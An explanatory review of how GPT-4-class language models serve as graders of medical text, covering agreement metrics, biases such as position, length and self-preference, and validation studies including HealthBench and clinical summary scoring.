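# Biases of GPT-4-style models as graders of medical text, and whether they can be corrected

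## Language models as graders of medical text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers to patients' questions, summaries of hospital records and drafts of clinical notes. Someone has to judge the quality of this text before anyone relies on it, and again each time a developer changes the model. Physicians can do this, but they are slow and expensive, so developers and researchers often have a second language model score the text, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". The grader is the model that does the scoring, the candidate answer is the text it scores, and the physician reference is the set of ratings by doctors or other clinical experts against which researchers check the grader. Most medical graders so far have been OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, or its successors GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

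Grading with language models saves a lot of labour. *Artificial Authority*, a review from the Mayo Clinic (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), describes VeriFact, a project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements taken from the hospital narratives of 100 patients. In another project, evaluating 94 medical questions and answers took a clinician about six hours, and about 35 minutes with a GPT-4o grader.

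### Why open-ended text needs a reader

A program can mark a multiple-choice exam by comparing letters. Older methods for marking free text compare its words with those of a reference text written by a person. BLEU, a metric developed for machine translation, counts the short runs of words that the two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Both metrics measure similarity, but in medicine two very similar sentences can have opposite meanings. "No evidence of pneumothorax" differs from "evidence of pneumothorax" by one word, yet only the second phrase indicates a collapsed lung.

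*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li et al., 2025) measured this problem with 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. A language model rewrote real reports to introduce either a clinically significant error, such as changing a 3 cm mass to 9 cm, or a clinically harmless change, and experienced clinicians checked the pairs. ROUGE-L gave the versions with significant errors an average of 87.9 out of 100 and the harmless versions 66.0. Some of that gap arises because the researchers kept more of the surrounding text around the significant errors, and shared text raises any overlap score. The two averages are therefore not a fair comparison, but the 87.9 still shows that ROUGE-L can give a high score to a report with a dangerous error. Such errors usually consist of one wrong number in an otherwise faithful report.

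Overlap scores also correlate weakly with human ratings. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, a systematic review of work on electronic health records, lists their rank correlations with the rated correctness of clinical summaries as 0.125 for BLEU and 0.16 for ROUGE-L, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

There is also usually no single correct text to compare a model's text with. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (Yim, Damm and colleagues, 2026), oncologists wrote case summaries for tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists discuss cancer patients, and rated summaries written by models. They often gave high marks to summaries quite unlike their own. In one case the oncologist's summary was far more detailed than the model's, but the model's still received five out of five on every criterion.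 A metric based on similarity to the oncologist's summary would have given it a lower score.

### What a grader receives and returns

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, write a grader as a function,

$$J(I, R, C) \rightarrow s$$

where *I* is the instruction or question that the candidate had to answer, *R* is one or more candidate answers, *C* is whatever else the grader sees, and *s* is the verdict. In a medical setting *C* usually includes a rubric, meaning a list of criteria, sometimes with points attached. It may also include a model answer by a physician, parts of the patient's record, a clinical guideline or a few examples that someone has already graded. All of this goes into the prompt as text. The verdict comes back as text too: a number, a label or a choice, often with a written justification.

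Graders give verdicts in three formats, which an invented case can illustrate. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The candidate answer is "Yes, ibuprofen is fine for a few days. Take it with food." This answer is clear and friendly, but it is wrong because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

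In pointwise grading, the grader scores this one answer on a scale. The instruction may be as loose as "rate the accuracy from 1 to 5", or it may include a rubric: five points for a warning about bleeding, three for suggesting a safer painkiller, and two for plain language. Under that rubric, the answer earns two points out of ten. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, uses similar rubrics, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

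In pairwise grading, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. If one answer recommends ibuprofen to a patient taking warfarin and the other says "Avoid ibuprofen while you take warfarin, and ask your pharmacist about paracetamol", a good grader picks the second. The grader doesn't have to decide what a score of "3" means, but its choice shows only which answer it preferred, not whether that answer is good. If both answers had recommended ibuprofen, one would still have won. Comparing every text with every other also takes many comparisons, since ten texts make 45 pairs.

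In pass-or-fail grading, the grader checks whether the text contains a defined fault. Here the question might be "Does the answer recommend a drug that is dangerous to combine with one the patient already takes?" The grader returns "yes" and the answer fails. The same answer would have passed if the question had been about invented references.

### How widely researchers use them

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the fullest count in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a scoping analysis, which maps a field's research without pooling the results into one estimate. They searched five databases for work published between January 2023 and February 2026 and kept 134 studies. Seven of these date from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

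OpenAI's models served as graders in 90 of the 134 studies, Google's in 35 and Anthropic's in 27; many studies used more than one family. GPT-4o was the most common single model, used in 34 studies. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version, was used in 17 and GPT-4.1 in 11. In total, 132 studies used the wording of the prompt to steer the grader. Eighteen pooled several verdicts by averaging or voting, in some cases from a panel of different models. Only eight used what the review calls calibration, meaning tests and adjustments for predictable bias, such as swapping the order of two answers or checking whether the grader favours longer texts or its own.

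A second scoping review from the same year, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on risk and governance. It sorts uses of graders into three tiers by how much a wrong verdict could harm patients, and proposes what validation, monitoring and paperwork each tier should require. It used a different search and included 49 studies, of which 42 relied mainly on pointwise grading. Thirty-six of the 49 reported no test for bias. Three tested the effect of answer order, two tested whether a model favours itself, and one tested the effect of length. Thirteen involved no human expert. The two reviews define their categories differently, so their percentages cannot be compared directly, but in both, most teams that used a medical grader published no check of its biases.

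### Kinds of bias

Zhou and colleagues separate judgment error from bias, two failures that earlier work often lumped together. A grader that lacks the fact about warfarin and therefore passes the ibuprofen answer has made a judgment error, because it has misjudged the quality of the text. Bias is a shift in the verdict caused by something irrelevant to quality, while the quality stays the same. The distinction matters because a better-informed model may make fewer judgment errors without being less biased.

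A grader has position bias if its verdict changes with the order of the texts, and length bias if it gives a longer text a higher score when that text is no better. Graders can also respond to other features of style, such as a confident tone, neat formatting or citations that don't support the text's claims. A grader is biased against a patient group if its verdict shifts with cues about race, sex, language or similar traits when the medical content is the same.

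Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output higher than equally good output from other models. Family preference is the same tendency towards text from another model of the same developer or model line, as when GPT-4o scores an answer by GPT-4.1 too highly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates family preference by never letting a model grade its own text. A grader offset is the amount by which one grader is more lenient or stricter than another, or than physicians, across all the text it grades.

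Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit these last three into one equation. Slightly simplified, the score that a grader gives to a text is

$$\text{score} = \delta + \beta S + \gamma\,[\text{own text}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}] + \text{noise}$$

Here *S* is the score from an independent reference, ideally human experts, and β is how closely the grader's score follows it. The offset δ applies to every text. The self-preference γ applies only when the grader wrote the text, and the family preference λ only when another model from the grader's family wrote it. In the paper's example, with β at 0.8, γ at 0.25 and no offset, a text with *S* = 0.5 receives 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the grader did.

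The term *S* matters most because, without an outside measure of quality, nobody can tell whether a model that gives its own answers the highest marks is favouring itself or simply writes the best answers. Leaving out δ can also suggest favouritism where there is none. A grader that is generous to everyone will appear to favour itself if one compares its scores with the experts' scores only on its own texts.

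### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to check a grader is percent agreement, the share of texts on which the grader and physicians reach the same verdict. This measure is easy to understand, but it can make a grader look better than it is when most of the texts are correct. Suppose physicians call 90 of 100 answers correct. A grader that passed all 100 without reading them would have 90% agreement, despite missing all ten incorrect answers.

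Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement would arise if the two raters kept their overall habits but handed out verdicts without looking at the texts. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

*Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by what that figure would be if the two raters always agreed. In the example, the physicians pass 90% of answers and the grader passes 100%, so by chance both would pass an answer 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 of the time and both would fail one 0.1 × 0 = 0 of the time. Chance agreement (*p*ₑ) is therefore 0.90, the same as observed agreement (*p*ₒ), so kappa is 0.

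A second hypothetical grader fails ten answers, five of which the physicians also failed. The grader and the physicians both pass 85 answers and both fail five, so percent agreement is 90%, the same as for the first grader. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44.

The gap is milder in real studies. Li and colleagues, who reviewed 134 studies, cite one in which a grader agreed with experts on 80% of items but kappa was only 0.59. However, when nearly all texts fall into one category, a few disagreements can make kappa low even between careful raters. In a study described by Genovese and colleagues, three experts rated each of 1,080 medical answers. At least two of the three agreed in 95.8% of cases, but chance-corrected agreement was modest because severe faults were so rare. It is best to have both raw and chance-corrected agreement, plus the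 number of bad answers the grader caught.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts rather than between the raters. By a common convention, which the *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* takes from Koo and Li, a value below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and above 0.9 is excellent.

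The intraclass correlation has two main versions. The consistency version ignores a constant difference between raters, while the absolute-agreement version falls as that difference grows. If physicians give three summaries 2, 3 and 4 points and a grader gives them 3, 4 and 5, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, since a consistency value above the agreement value is a sign of systematic error. Many papers instead report an ordinary correlation coefficient, which also ignores a constant difference and would be 1 for this grader.

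### Physicians as the yardstick

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well physicians agree with each other, and often they don't agree very well. In the VeriFact project, clinicians who checked the same statements agreed on 88.5% of them when a model had broken the text into single claims, and on 66.6% when the statements were whole sentences written by doctors. Li and colleagues' radiology study compared six radiologists who had counted the clinically significant errors in the same reports. The average correlation between two radiologists ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the type of error and the set of reports.

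Some disagreement between physicians is carelessness, but much of it is honest difference of opinion about what matters for a patient. A grader cannot match two doctors who contradict each other, so the sensible test is whether it agrees with a physician about as well as another physician would. In MedHELM, a large benchmark of medical tasks, the intraclass correlation between a panel of graders and clinicians was 0.47, slightly higher than the 0.43 between clinicians that Li and colleagues give in their governance review.

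The comparison still depends on how researchers build the physician reference. One grader in the 134-study review matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority of experts on only 51%. Even a grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other may be consistently stricter or consistently more lenient when it disagrees, whereas two doctors may each be the stricter one in about half of their disagreements.

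That difference matters when someone uses the grader to rank models, as most benchmarks do. Random error largely averages out. If a grader's scores are typically too high or too low by about one point, at random, the average over 1,000 answers will be off by only about 0.03. With pass-or-fail verdicts, random error also shrinks the gap between models but doesn't change their order. Two models with true pass rates of 80% and 70% would come out at 74% and 66% under a grader that flips one verdict in ten at random. Randomising the order of answers in pairwise grading works for a similar reason, because a bias toward the first answer then helps each model about equally often.

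One-sided error does not shrink as the test grows, and the harm it does depends on whether it affects every model equally. Suppose physicians would give model A an average of 3.6 and model B 3.5. A grader that is 0.4 points too generous to both reports 4.0 and 3.9. The order is right, but anyone using a pass mark of 3.8 would wrongly approve both models, and only a sample graded by physicians would reveal the mistake. If the grader instead adds 0.2 points to B alone, because B writes longer answers or belongs to the same model family as the grader, B moves ahead with 3.7, and grading another 10,000 answers would only make the wrong order look more certain.

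## GPT-4-class graders and doctors scoring the same clinical summaries

The strongest evidence for using language models as medical graders comes from a Wisconsin hospital system. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had several models score summaries of patient records that seven physicians had already scored. The best model's scores largely rose and fell with the physicians' scores. It took 22 seconds and cost five cents per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes at an estimated cost of $50.

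### Scoring summaries on nine attributes

Each summary condensed the notes from three to five earlier visits for a doctor who was about to see the patient. GPT-4o and two smaller models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, wrote the summaries. The physicians scored them with PDSQI-9, an instrument the same group introduced in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). An older instrument for clinical notes did not cover faults typical of language models, such as invented facts.

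PDSQI-9 has nine items: cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and stigmatizing. "Synthesized" measures whether the summary draws the information together instead of listing it. "Stigmatizing" is a yes-or-no item about language that demeans the patient. The other eight items are scored from 1 to 5.

The graders received the same material as the physicians: the original notes, the summary, the specialty of the doctor it was meant for, and the rubric with a definition of each grade. Some prompts also included up to five examples graded by physicians. Croxford and colleagues used 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing. They ran each grader seven times on every test summary and compared the median of those runs with the physicians' median score.

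| Grader | Set-up | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | Median difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | five examples | 0.818 | 0.677 | 0 |
| o3-mini | no examples | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no examples | 0.762 | 0.613 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | no examples | 0.730 | 0.574 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | five examples | 0.698 | 0.532 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | no examples | 0.733 | 0.429 | +1 |
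| Mixtral 8x22B | fine-tuned | 0.746 | 0.459 | +1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no examples | 0.332 | 0.151 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuned | 0.560 | 0.350 | 0 |

The best result was 0.818, from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers). That score is good by the usual convention, while GPT-4o's 0.730 is moderate. Adding examples to the prompt made little difference to either model's result.

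The researchers first fine-tuned each model, or trained it further for this task, on the physicians' scores. To make it less generous, they then showed it pairs of verdicts in which the right answer was the physicians' median and the wrong answer was the same scores raised by one point. Llama 3.1 8B improved a lot but still performed well below a GPT-4o that had not been fine-tuned. Mixtral 8x22B hardly changed, and its median score was still a point too high.

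That generosity barely affects the intraclass correlation, because Croxford and colleagues used the consistency version, which ignores a constant difference between raters. GPT-4o and the untrained Mixtral 8x22B do equally well on that measure. They differ clearly on Krippendorff's alpha (0.574 and 0.429, respectively), a chance-corrected measure that also falls when one rater is always higher. The best-performing model, o3-mini, was also generous, but less so. Its scores typically either matched the physicians' or exceeded them by one point. It is therefore better suited to ranking summaries than to deciding whether a summary reaches a fixed pass mark.

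The 0.818 also appears to pool the scores on all the attributes, since 40 summaries alone would give a much wider margin of error than the reported 0.772 to 0.854. If so, some of the agreement comes from differences between attributes. A grader that couldn't tell a good summary from a bad one would still show some agreement with physicians if it gave every summary a high mark for comprehensibility and a low one for synthesis, and physicians usually did the same.

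Two further checks support the result. When o3-mini replaced one of the seven physicians, the group's agreement did not change significantly, though one rater in seven has limited influence on that figure. On 31 lists of diagnoses from another hospital's records, o3-mini's intraclass correlation with human raters was 0.710.

Croxford and colleagues also had several graders discuss each summary before scoring it. The best of these panels, all o3-mini, reached 0.768, less than o3-mini alone. In one case, the physicians' median score for organization was 3, and o3-mini alone also gave a 3 because one event was out of place. In the panel, one member was told to score high and another to score low, but both treated the chronological order as proof of good organization and gave a 5. The panel's one advantage was that its errors fell more evenly above and below the physicians' scores.

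GPT-4o graded the summaries and was also one of the three that wrote them, so it could have favoured its own work. The researchers found no sign of this. GPT-4o scored its own summaries at least one point lower than Mixtral 8x22B did on 55% of the attributes. But Mixtral generally tended to score a point too high, so almost any grader would seem strict in comparison.

### A grader that wrote one of the answers

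GPT-4o did much worse in a study by John Snow Labs. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) compared it with two of the company's own medical language models, a small one called MedS and a larger one called MedM. Physicians wrote 500 new cases so that no model could have been trained on them. About a quarter asked for a summary of a patient's case, and the rest were questions about clinical notes, research papers or general medicine.

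Doctors compared the models' outputs in pairs, without names and in shuffled order. They judged factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness separately, and for each they chose the better output, called the two equal or rejected both. On summaries, they preferred MedS in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 25% for factuality, 48% and 25% for clinical relevance, and 42% and 25% for conciseness. The results were closer on general medical questions without a source text, where MedS led by five percentage points on factuality but did not beat GPT-4o on clinical relevance.

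The researchers then added GPT-4o as another rater. They gave it each case with the unlabelled outputs of all three models, including its own. They prompted it to rank the outputs on factual accuracy, clinical relevance and conciseness, from the viewpoint of a physician who has to make reliable decisions efficiently.

GPT-4o's ratings differed considerably from the doctors'. To explain the gap, Kocaman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have recognised its own answers and favoured them. But they also mention a preference for MedS that held "even when evaluated by a larger general purpose model", and they present the ratings only in a chart.

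Even if GPT-4o had clearly preferred its own answers, the design could not have separated self-preference from other causes. GPT-4o may have missed factual errors that the doctors caught, regardless of their source, or valued detail more than they did. The tasks also differed, since the doctors compared two outputs at a time and gave a separate verdict on each criterion, while GPT-4o had to weigh all three criteria in one ranking. It would have helped to have a grader from another developer rank the same outputs. If that grader had also placed GPT-4o's answers higher than the doctors did, self-recognition could not have been the whole explanation.

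The doctors' judgments were also inconsistent. When three of them judged the factuality of MedS and GPT-4o on the same cases, the intraclass correlation ranged from −0.35 to 0.33, depending on the version used. After two weeks, they changed about 17% of their own verdicts. Any other rater, human or machine, would probably have disagreed with them often.

### Choosing the better of two summaries

In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) used GPT-4-turbo, a faster version of GPT-4, to compare summaries by Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5, so the grader was not judging its own summaries. The texts came from five public collections of patients' questions, answers to medical questions, and online conversations between patients and doctors. Four medical experts judged 246 of the same pairs. Both the experts and the grader could choose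 a winner or declare a tie.

Li and colleagues contrast two agreement rates for GPT-4-turbo. Averaged over the five collections, it agreed with the majority of the experts on 51.6% of pairs and with at least one expert on 83.1%. The higher rate is less impressive than it looks because all four experts agreed on only 19.2% of pairs. On the rest, they gave at least two of the three possible verdicts, so a grader guessing at random would match at least one expert on at least 60% of all pairs.

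A fairer test leaves out one expert at a time and compares both that expert and the grader with the majority of the other three. The left-out experts matched this majority on 45.1% of pairs and GPT-4-turbo on 47.0%. By this measure, GPT-4-turbo was about as good as an expert, but this is an easy standard to meet because the experts agreed so little, with an average kappa between 0.04 and 0.24 depending on the collection. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained specifically on biomedical text, matched the majority least often of the graders tested, at 38.3%.

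The disagreements mattered less for the overall ranking of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Excluding ties, Llama 2 won 65.9% of comparisons according to GPT-4-turbo and 68.3% according to the experts. On one collection of patients' questions, however, GPT-4-turbo chose Llama 2 more often, while the experts chose GPT-3.5 slightly more often.

Two people without medical training also judged the pairs from the three collections with the simplest texts. GPT-4-turbo agreed with them on 64.3% of pairs and with the experts on 50.7%. When the grader and the lay readers both disagreed with the experts, they often preferred extra detail or smoother wording, while the experts cared more about whether the summary was faithful to the clinical facts. This is more worrying than the low overall agreement, because a preference for fluent text would consistently help models that write well.

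#### Position bias

GPT-4-turbo judged each pair of summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. On average, 24.8% of its verdicts changed with the order. The rates were 12% and 16% in the two datasets of patients' questions, but between 26% and 36% in the datasets of answers and conversations, where the texts were longer and more complex.

The researchers corrected for position bias by counting a summary as the winner only if it won in both orders, and recording a tie otherwise. This rule prevents a summary from winning because of its place in the prompt, but it requires a second run and produces fewer decisive verdicts. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the experts more often on the pairs where it had shown position bias (63%) than on the others (49%). Chen and colleagues suggest that the model reproduces different human preferences when two summaries are about equally good. The tie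 rule is a simpler explanation. The experts' majority verdict was a tie on nearly half of all pairs, so turning an unstable verdict into a tie would often match it. The higher agreement did not appear in the two collections of answers, where the experts declared fewer ties.

#### A fuller prompt

The first prompt named four criteria (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance) without defining them, and told the grader to ignore the order of the summaries. A fuller version defined each criterion and led the grader through the comparison step by step. It also told the grader to balance brevity against detail, look for invented content and check factual consistency.

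With the fuller prompt, average agreement with the expert majority rose from 47.9% to 51.6%. It increased in four collections and fell from 62% to 58% in the fifth. With about 50 pairs in each collection, none of these changes was statistically significant, so the prompt may have helped a little or not at all. It did not eliminate position bias, since the researchers measured the 24.8% figure using this prompt.

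### Narrower questions

Agreement can be much higher when the grader answers a specific question instead of choosing the better summary. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested this on a Mayo Clinic chatbot that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Both the chatbot and the grader ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the result isn't direct evidence about GPT-4.

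The grader's prompt laid out the physicians' rubric as a decision tree. The grader first determined whether the chatbot was supposed to answer the question. If so, it checked whether the answer was accurate, relevant and safe, using approved clinical guidance supplied in the prompt. If not, it checked whether the chatbot had properly declined. The team refined the prompt on 132 simulated questions, then used it unchanged on 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians had independently classified each exchange and settled their disagreements, with a third physician's help where necessary.

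The grader and the physicians chose the same one of four labels in 93.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.852. The grader rejected 322 of the 357 responses that the physicians considered wrong, and 50 of the 928 that they considered right. In half of those 50, the physicians had accepted relevant information from the chatbot that didn't quite answer the question, for example about the timing of recovery. The grader's strict and lenient errors partly cancelled out, so it put the chatbot's overall accuracy at 71.1%, close to the physicians' 72.2%.

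The same model wrote and graded the responses, so it could have overlooked errors when grading for the same reasons it made them when writing. According to the physicians' labels, the grader missed 35 errors, but the labels don't show whether a different model would have caught more of them.

Other narrow tasks have given similar results. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a panel of ten graders checked whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. On summaries from a GPT-4o-based system, the panel's kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician checked 200 verdicts from a diagnosis grader and agreed with 96.5%.

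Human experts can disagree even when they have explicit criteria. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, collected 2,800 answers by 28 AI systems to patients' questions about a hospital stay. Three experts judged whether each answer addressed the question, used the evidence in the patient's notes, and used general medical knowledge. Despite written definitions, all three gave the same label on the first point for only 40.2% of answers. That rose to 75.7% when a partial answer counted as a "yes", which suggests that much of the disagreement was about whether an answer was partial or complete. Chance-corrected agreement on the three points was 0.35, 0.22 and 0.16, although the second figure is low partly because most answers received the same label.

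Soni and Demner-Fushman tested automatic measures of text similarity rather than language models as graders. One of these, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the words' meanings instead of the words themselves. Using clinicians' answers as the reference, BERTScore ranked the 28 systems in roughly the same order as experts did on whether the question had been answered, with a rank correlation of 0.56. This required a clinician to write only one reference answer per question, which is far less work than judging every system's answer. However, the measure is less reliable for judging a single answer than for ranking systems.

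### Faults that are visible in the text

Graders may do well when the criterion is observable in the text and badly when they have to notice what is missing. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye patients' questions, fits this idea. A grader's kappa with a senior ophthalmologist was 0.788 for accuracy and 0.791 for empathy, but only 0.436 for completeness. The ophthalmologist and a junior doctor reached 0.572 on completeness, so people found it harder too, but the grader's agreement dropped much further.

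*Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, a pilot study by Vasilev and colleagues, compared LLM graders with experts on summaries of health records. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that graders perform poorly on redundancy, coherence, grammar and the detection of hallucinations (invented content). The first three can be judged from the summary alone. BERTScore, an automatic metric, correlated better with the experts' opinions than the graders did.

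Part of this weakness may be a statistical effect. Experts gave most of the summaries high scores for grammar and coherence, which left little variation for a grader's scores to follow. But Vasilev and colleagues also found that the graders often detected serious shortcomings and deducted points for them under the wrong criterion. If a grader takes a point off coherence because a diagnosis is missing, for example, its coherence score is wrong and its completeness score may be too high.

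Scoring redundancy also takes more judgment than it seems to. Three potassium readings in one summary may be clutter for a surgeon and a useful trend for a kidney specialist. So does scoring organization and synthesis, where GPT-4o's scores in the Wisconsin study were noticeably further from the physicians' than o3-mini's. On one summary, the physicians' median score for synthesis was 2. GPT-4o gave it a 5 and praised its grouping of themes, while o3-mini gave it a 2 because the loosely grouped statements did not set priorities for the emergency doctor who would read them.

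Hallucinations raise a different difficulty, because an invented fact can look normal until someone compares it with the source. Chen and colleagues tested their system's ability to detect false statements in 100 summaries of patients' questions, ten of which contained one. They report 93% accuracy with no false alarms, which implies that the system caught only three of the ten. Their reported sensitivity of 65% is higher because it averages the system's results on summaries with and without false statements.

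Graders can do better when they have the source and check one claim at a time. Li and colleagues report 89% agreement between grader and clinicians for VeriFact's statement-by-statement checks. The panel's kappa of 0.81 on the presence of facts suggests that completeness is also easier to grade when someone has listed what the summary should contain. These studies used different models and texts, so the comparison is loose, but the precision of the grader's question seems to matter more than whether the fault is visible.

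A precise question does not always produce high agreement. Li and colleagues compare agreement rates for 13 studies, and the lowest, 66%, came from a task with only four labels. The grader, GPT-5.2, had to say whether a medical term had been matched to the correct entry in a standard vocabulary, one that was too broad, one that was too narrow, or an unrelated one. The labels were clear, but choosing between them required fine medical distinctions.

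## GPT-4.1 as the grader of HealthBench

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the tested model has to answer. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, and GPT-4.1 decides separately whether the answer meets each one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all used HealthBench in the reports they publish with new models (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, *HealthBench-Psych*, 2026).

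### From criteria to a score

Each criterion describes something an answer might contain and carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used 41,180 of these criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?*, a study of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. About 30% of the criteria described faults, and the median summary was graded on 12 criteria.

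GPT-4.1 grades one criterion at a time, given the conversation, the answer, and the criterion with its points. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompt, which requires an explanation and a verdict of true or false. An answer must meet every part of a criterion to get "true". When a criterion describes a fault, the grader must return "true" if the answer has that fault, so a good answer should get "false". The prompt includes examples of this because a grader that confused "the criterion is met" with "the answer is good" would penalise good answers.

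The score for one conversation is the total for all the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points alone:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here *w* is the number of points for a criterion, and *z* is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin has missed a dose and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The rubric gives 10 points for warning that the combination can cause bleeding and 5 for suggesting paracetamol. It subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one, a criterion taken from HealthBench. An answer that does all three earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 of the 15 available points, or 47%. If the grader overlooks the double dose, the same answer gets 15 out of 15.

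A single wrong verdict can matter even more when a rubric covers the same point twice. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe a test of their company's medical assistant on the case of a haemophilia patient whose bleeding would not stop. The rubric gave 10 points for telling the user to call for help at the start of the answer, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for specific doses of the clotting factor. It also took away 10 for not directing the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but left out the call for help and the doses, which comes to −3 out of 25, or −12%. A grader that wrongly found a call for help would have given it 17 out of 25, or 68%.

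HealthBench averages the conversation scores and then raises the average to zero if it is negative. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that single conversations can keep a negative score. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a different procedure, which raises each negative conversation score to zero before averaging. This can raise a model's overall score but never lower it. They compare their assistant's 0.68 on HealthBench's hardest conversations with GPT-5's published 0.46. If they followed the procedure they describe, it may account for part of that lead.

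### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 on 34 "consensus criteria", general requirements that apply to many conversations, such as making an emergency referral early and clearly. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the data, which contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, an answer and a criterion. Exactly two physicians gave a verdict in 94% of cases.

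OpenAI reports agreement as macro F1. This measure starts with a separate F1 for each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met":

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For the verdict "not met", *TP* counts the times both the grader and a physician gave it, *FP* the times only the grader did, and *FN* the times only the physician did. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 values for the two verdicts. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark modelled on HealthBench, notes that macro F1 is less sensitive than raw agreement to one verdict being much more common.

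Since 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", a grader that always answered "met" would get a macro F1 of 0.44, and one that guessed "met" at random 77% of the time would get 0.50.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707, while physicians scored 0.681 against each other. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other.

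### How much physicians disagree

Physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of this disagreement. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. No two medical specialties differed significantly in their rate of disagreement, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the overall rate by 0.06 percentage points.

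Missing information made the clearest difference to how often physicians disagreed. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where medical knowledge itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Fuller descriptions of the patient's situation would probably reduce disagreement, though perhaps not by much, since these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

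This disagreement limits the macro F1 that any grader can reach. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this limit, rather than a weakness of the model, best explains GPT-4.1's score of 0.709.

A rough calculation suggests that a grader could score higher than GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709. If two physicians judged every case, disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and gave a verdict of "met" 77% of the time, one physician's macro F1 against the other would be 0.68, which matches the real data. Under the same assumptions, a grader that matched every unanimous verdict would score between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it handled the split cases. GPT-4.1 must therefore also contradict physicians in a fair number of cases where they agree with each other.

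### Criteria that physicians did not check

OpenAI's check leaves out most of the verdicts that make up a HealthBench score. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) were written for a single conversation, and the validation data contain no physician verdicts on such criteria. They often concern particular facts, such as whether the answer states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. GPT-4.1 might grade these better than the criteria OpenAI checked because they are precise, or worse because some require more medical knowledge.

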